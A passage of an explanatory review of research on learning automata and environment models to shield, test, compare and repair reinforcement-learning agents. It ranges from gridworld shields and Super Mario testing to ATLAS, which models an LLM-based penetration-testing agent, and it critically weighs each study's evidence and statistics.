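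Their method assumes that the agent's and the environment's moves together determine the outcome. Randomness is allowed if it appears as a visible move of the environment, such as the random step of a second robot. A hidden cause of slipping would break the assumption, and the researchers removed such randomness from their benchmarks. The main advantage of the MDP version is that it can represent hidden randomness, such as a floor that is slippery one time in ten.

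Early in training, the agent has little data to rule out merges, so ordinary RPNI merges too many states. One bad experience can then make many harmless actions look dangerous. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two states only if some sufficiently long sequence in the traces occurs from both. Like the Graz team, they count untried actions as safe.

Their experiments covered more kinds of task, including deep RL agents that learned from camera-like images. On all seven benchmarks, shielded agents had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour, on average over 30 runs. Compared with unshielded training, the number fell by about 77% in a car-racing game, but only by about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623, in a gridworld with two robots. The final policies were mostly as good as those trained without a shield, or better. The share of test episodes without an accident rose from 57% to 100%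 in a taxi task, but fell from 80% to 73% in the two-robot gridworld, probably because the shield also blocked useful exploration.

Waga and colleagues prove that their shield prevents every violation once the learned model captures all the behaviour of the real system. They also point out that the shield restricts what the agent tries, which limits what the model can learn from. Their argument for safety in the limit assumes that the agent eventually explores every action the shield allows. Neither team compared its method with the other's, so there is no direct evidence on which works better.

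### Könighofer's more recent work

Könighofer and Pranger have continued to work on shields, but two papers from June 2026 start from a model that the user provides and do not use automata learning. Neither paper lists Aichernig, Tappler or Muškardin as an author.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that adds shields to standard RL programs in Python. It blocks actions above a fixed risk limit, or falls back on the least risky action if all of them exceed the limit. The limit applies to each decision, so risks can still add up over an episode. The software automatically generates the model it needs for a family of gridworlds. Pranger and Könighofer describe specifying the model as the remaining requirement for other environments, so a learned model could be useful there.

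The second paper, *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, including Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), aims to explain what a shield does. A shield is normally a large table of states and permitted actions, which is hard for a person to read. Rieder and colleagues turn this table into small decision trees. One tree classifies how dangerous the current situation is, and another shows which actions the shield allows. For a simulated three-lane motorway, they replaced a table of 232,216 entries with a first tree of 57 nodes and further trees averaging 45 nodes. They measured only the size of the trees and left testing whether people understand them to future work.

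### Agents that cannot see the full state

Muškardin, Tappler, Aichernig and Pill showed in *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* (2022) that learned models can also help an agent with its task. Their agents receive only partial observations, so two corridors may look identical although the goal lies to the left in one and to the right in the other. As the agent trains, IOALERGIA learns an MDP from its episodes. The software tracks the current state of that MDP and gives it to the agent as an additional observation. This state depends on how the agent reached a corridor, so it can differ between the two. The agent can then use ordinary Q-learning without a separate memory of past steps. The team compared this method with six deep RL methods that used recurrent neural networks or a fixed memory, and reported promising performance.

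## Can these methods find and repair faults in trained AI systems?

The hidden system can be a trained neural network as well as an agent's surroundings. Muškardin applied L* to recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. One network was trained on a language of 0s and 1s whose smallest DFA has five states, and it classified every training and validation word correctly. Earlier extraction methods returned those five states, wrongly suggesting that the network had learned the language perfectly. Muškardin chose test words differently, by going to states of the current hypothesis and trying new continuations from there. After 1,428 tests, this method found a word that the network misclassified. More errors followed quickly, and the learned automaton grew to 431 states.

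Random sampling needed 33,929 tests to find its first such error and stopped at 46 states. However, sampling can come with a statistical guarantee. For a network trained on balanced brackets, it produced a model that should, with 99% confidence, disagree with the network on at most one word in 1,000. Muškardin's tests then found further disagreements after about 166 words on average. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only words drawn the same way as the sample.

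A network's language may not be regular, so L* can keep finding counterexamples forever unless the user sets a limit. The method also needs a small set of input symbols, so it can't handle the data most networks work with. Some researchers hoped to get around this by clustering a network's internal memory states and treating each cluster as a state of an automaton. Muškardin and colleagues tested this on networks whose correct automata they knew. With eight clusters per automaton state, the clusters matched the states perfectly in 58% of networks trained on regular languages, but in only 2.6% of those trained on languages that need a stack, such as balanced brackets. They expect clustering to fail for natural language too.

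### Testing an agent that plays Super Mario

Developers usually judge an RL agent by its average reward over complete episodes, and a rare dangerous situation barely affects that average. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano, Aichernig and Könighofer (2022) create such situations on purpose. They tested a publicly available deep RL agent for the video game Super Mario Bros. Their method does not learn an automaton.

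The method begins with a depth-first search that plays the game, backing up and trying another action whenever Mario loses a life, until it reaches the goal. Boundary states are the states on the successful route where the search had to back up. Mario can still survive there, but a wrong action can make losing a life inevitable. If the environment behaves randomly, the search has to repeat each action. To have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome whose probability is 10%, it needs log(1 − 0.9)/log(1 − 0.1), or about 22 tries.

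Each safety test replays the search's actions up to a boundary state and then gives the agent control for 40 steps. The agent fails if Mario loses a life. The search reached the goal from that same state, so survival was possible. Another set of tests starts slightly before or after each boundary state, and a further set tries every combination of actions just before it.

All of these test sets found violations in every agent, even after 80,000 training episodes. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10% of the basic tests, while the agent with the most moves available failed about 38%.

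For that second agent, the basic tests found no violations at the third and fourth boundary states, but the tests that started slightly earlier or later did. As with the Bluetooth chips, a failed test proves that there is a fault, but passing shows only that the agent was safe from that starting point under the random events of that run. The team ran each test ten times, but an agent that fails one time in twenty still has about a 60% chance of passing all ten (0.95¹⁰).

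To measure performance, the team used fuzzing, a software-testing technique that generates many unusual inputs. A genetic algorithm started with the search's solution and produced 50 generations of altered and recombined action sequences, favouring those that made progress, finished quickly and reached new states. Each agent then took over partway through these sequences, and the team compared its reward with that of the original sequence. When agents took over early, only the well-trained agent with the fewest moves did better than the fuzzed sequences. The search took minutes and the fuzzing a few hours on an ordinary laptop, whereas training had taken several days on a computing cluster.

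Agents with higher rewards also tended to be safer (the correlation between reward and failures was −0.7), but among the agents with little training, the safest one had the lowest reward.

### Learning a model of continuous movement

The Mario tests need a simulator but no model of it. With a learned model, testers can also steer an agent into a chosen situation and calculate its chances from there. But position and speed are continuous, so a recording almost never contains the same state twice, and IOALERGIA has nothing to merge.

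*Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) solves this by clustering states. The method starts with 2,500 episodes recorded from an agent that someone else has trained. If the states have many dimensions, it reduces them to a few. It then groups similar states into 128 to about 1,000 clusters, depending on the task, and replaces each state in the episodes with its cluster number. IOALERGIA can then learn an MDP from these episodes.

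This first model is often inaccurate, so the software improves it in rounds. In each round, PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic models, computes the policy with the best chance of reaching the goal in the learned MDP. The software runs that policy in the simulator, adds 50 new episodes to the data, and learns the MDP again. During these runs, the observed cluster sometimes matches no successor in the model, so the software tracks up to four candidate states at once and gives more weight to those whose clusters are close to the measurement.

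The team used four standard control problems. The results below are for the best version of each model, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Recorded states | States in the MDP | How well its policy worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | 210,000 | 472 | Reached the target within 100 steps in 42% of episodes |
| Lunar Lander | 560,000 | 1,122 | Landed successfully in 81% of episodes |
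| Mountain Car | 300,000 | 363 | Average reward of −136, against −110 for the recorded agent |
| Cartpole (balance a pole on a cart) | 500,000 | 213 | Average reward of 195, the usual threshold for a solution |

These policies often received less reward than deep RL agents, but the aim was a small model that people can analyse. Controlling a simulated pendulum with only a few hundred states is still impressive.

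The result depends heavily on the abstraction. The 81% for Lunar Lander required choosing useful features by hand, which took at most a few hours per task. With automatic reduction the figure fell to 35%, although in most of the remaining attempts the lander hovered near the landing site and did not crash.

The automatic version keeps the combinations of measurements that best predict the recorded agent's actions. This suits imitating the agent but could hide a fault. If the agent ignores a warning sign, the sign doesn't help predict its actions, so the reduction may discard it. Safe and dangerous states can then end up in the same cluster. If 5% of the situations in a cluster always end in a crash and the rest never do, a model that doesn't separate them gives all of them a 5% risk. IOALERGIA can sometimes separate them by what happened before, but only if the traces contain enough examples.

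### Comparing two agents

Muškardin's thesis uses these models for differential testing, which compares two agents in the same situations. When a single agent fails from a difficult state, it is often unclear whether a better agent could have succeeded. Comparing two agents avoids this problem, because both should fail if success is impossible.

The software first looks for states where the choice of action matters. An agent trained with deep Q-learning (DQN) estimates the future reward for every action, and the importance of a state is the gap between the highest and lowest of these estimates. The software adds up these gaps over 1,000 episodes to calculate the importance of each cluster. For each of the ten most important clusters, it tunes the learned MDP until the MDP yields a policy that reliably reaches the cluster. That policy controls each test until the cluster is reached, and then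 one of the two agents takes over.

Muškardin compared publicly available agents trained with DQN and with PPO, another popular deep RL algorithm:

| Task | Average reward, DQN | Average reward, PPO | Clusters with a significant difference | Agent that failed more often there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 280 | 283 | 8 of 10 | PPO, every time |
| Cartpole | 200 | 200 | 6 of 10 | DQN, every time |

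In Cartpole, both agents had perfect scores under ordinary evaluation, so the test found something that the average reward did not show.

The statistics are weaker than they look, however, because the software checks for a significant difference after every run, up to 8,000 times per cluster, and stops as soon as it finds one. With that many checks, false alarms will occur much more often than the nominal 5%. The result is still convincing because the differences always favour the same agent. If the agents were equally good, that would happen less than 1% of the time with eight significant differences and about 3% of the time with six.

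The DQN agent's own estimates determined which clusters counted as important, which could have biased the comparison. Muškardin points out that DQN did better in one task and worse in the other. The method also works only for agents with a fixed list of actions, so it would not suit a robot arm that can apply any amount of force.

### Are these tests better than others?

There is little evidence on this. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and two colleagues (2024) observed that few studies compared methods for testing trained policies, and that nobody had yet tried to replicate one. They re-examined MDPFuzz, another group's fuzzing method, which alters starting situations and keeps those that lower the agent's reward or lead to unfamiliar states.

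Researchers replicating MDPFuzz found serious bugs in the original code, so they wrote their own version and tried it on seven problems. In most cases, MDPFuzz found more faults when they switched off the search for unfamiliar states, which contradicted the original paper.

The comparison covered MDPFuzz, the simplified version and random testing, so it is not direct evidence about the Graz methods. But the Mario fuzzer also rewards new states, and gives them the most weight, so Mazouni and Gotlieb's result is a good reason to check whether that helps. Muškardin did not compare differential testing with STARLA, another method for testing RL agents. He explains that STARLA is designed to expose as many failures as possible rather than to cover important situations, and that its developers define failure in Cartpole differently.

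### Repairing a policy

In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (2024), Tappler, Pferscher, Aichernig and Könighofer use test data to train an agent. Fuzzing produces action sequences that solve the task, and the agent learns from them as it would from a human expert's demonstrations. If safety tests then expose dangerous behaviour, they use more fuzzing to search for safe ways out of those situations and train the agent on the results.

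This method doesn't learn an automaton either. Muškardin's thesis mentions policy repair only as a possible future use for learned environment models. Since the repair relies on known failures, an agent may pass the tests that exposed its old fault and still fail elsewhere, so it needs new tests after every repair.

Tappler's later work in Vienna improves a policy without retraining it. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) uses if-then rules instead of automata. The software extracts rules from an agent's behaviour, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". It uses symmetries of the environment, supplied by the user, to produce the same rule for the other directions, and then forces the agent to obey these rules. If the average reward rises significantly, the agent had learned the right behaviour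 in one situation but not in similar ones.

Tappler and colleagues used extracted rule sets to look for weaknesses in trained AI systems on six Pac-Man levels and five driving simulations. Depending on the environment, between 5% and 16% of the rule sets revealed a weakness. The lowest figure is no higher than the 5% significance threshold, so chance might explain it. In three of the driving simulations, random rules revealed more weaknesses than the extracted ones.

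The improvements are more persuasive. Combining the useful rules raised the average reward in all eleven environments, though only slightly at a simulated road intersection. In the full-sized Pac-Man level, the reward rose from 1,591 to 2,014, whereas doubling the training time instead gave 1,552. In one motorway simulation, it rose from 48 to 194, compared with 74 after longer training. Like a shield, the rules override the agent's choices and leave its neural network unchanged, so the agent loses the benefit without them.

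### Agents built on language models

The agents discussed so far chose from a short list of moves, but an agent built on a large language model can write any command and gets free text back. *ATLAS* (2026), by Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues including Könighofer and Tappler, applies automata learning to such agents.

The team tested HackingBuddyGPT, a research tool in which a language model, here DeepSeek V4 Flash, looks for security weaknesses. They recorded 20 attempts on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines, with up to 20 turns per attempt.

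Almost every line in these logs is unique, so they need an abstraction, and here a language model creates it too. It reads all the logs for a machine and proposes categories for what the agent did and what it found out. In a second pass, it merges categories that mean the same thing. Finally, it goes through each log again and assigns every step one category for the action and one for the result.

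ALERGIA, the older algorithm behind IOALERGIA, then learns a Markov chain from the abstracted logs, using AALpy. A Markov chain is like an MDP without a choice of actions, which is appropriate here because the agent's choices are part of the behaviour being modelled.

On one machine, the chain showed that the agent usually began by gathering information and often wrote malformed commands after a certain routine query. After discovering the decisive weakness, the agent used it immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. This inefficiency is hard to notice in a single log. But the chain doesn't show why it occurs, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say they do not know exactly why the agent took one of the unnecessary steps.

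Every path in that chain eventually led to success. This is limited evidence, since an agent that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20 attempts. With so few logs, ALERGIA may also merge states that behave differently. At ε = 0.05, two states that each occur 20 times stay separate only if their proportions differ by more than 0.61.

The abstraction can also hide a fault. DeepSeek V4 Flash both produced the behaviour and sorted it into categories. If it puts a harmless command and a harmful one into the same category, the two will be indistinguishable in the chain, however many logs the team collects.

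Simplifying the finished chain for human readers adds to this risk. The team reduced one chain from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest paths to success. They reduced another from 41 to 7 by dropping unlikely transitions and merging states that the agent moved between in loops. In the second chain, reading a particular file was important for success, but some of the states in which the agent read it were merged into one of these groups. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

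To check that the chains contain useful knowledge, they used them to help two much smaller language models with the same 12 machines. Each small model made 60 attempts with each kind of help:

| Help from the learned chain | Successes, 8-billion-parameter model | Successes, 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| The most common steps to success | 1 | 7 |
| A short written strategy | 5 | 7 |
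| A detailed written guide | 5 | 13 |
| One suggestion at a time | 17 | 23 |

For the last kind of help, the software tracked the small model's position in the chain and suggested only the next step, because the small models otherwise failed to track their position in a longer plan.

This shows that the chains preserve information about how to succeed on these machines, but it tests less directly whether they describe the original agent accurately. The step-by-step help also included measures against repetition and dead ends, which may account for part of the improvement. The check did not involve people, although the chains are mainly meant to help people understand an agent. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues plan user studies and trials with agents that browse the web and write software.
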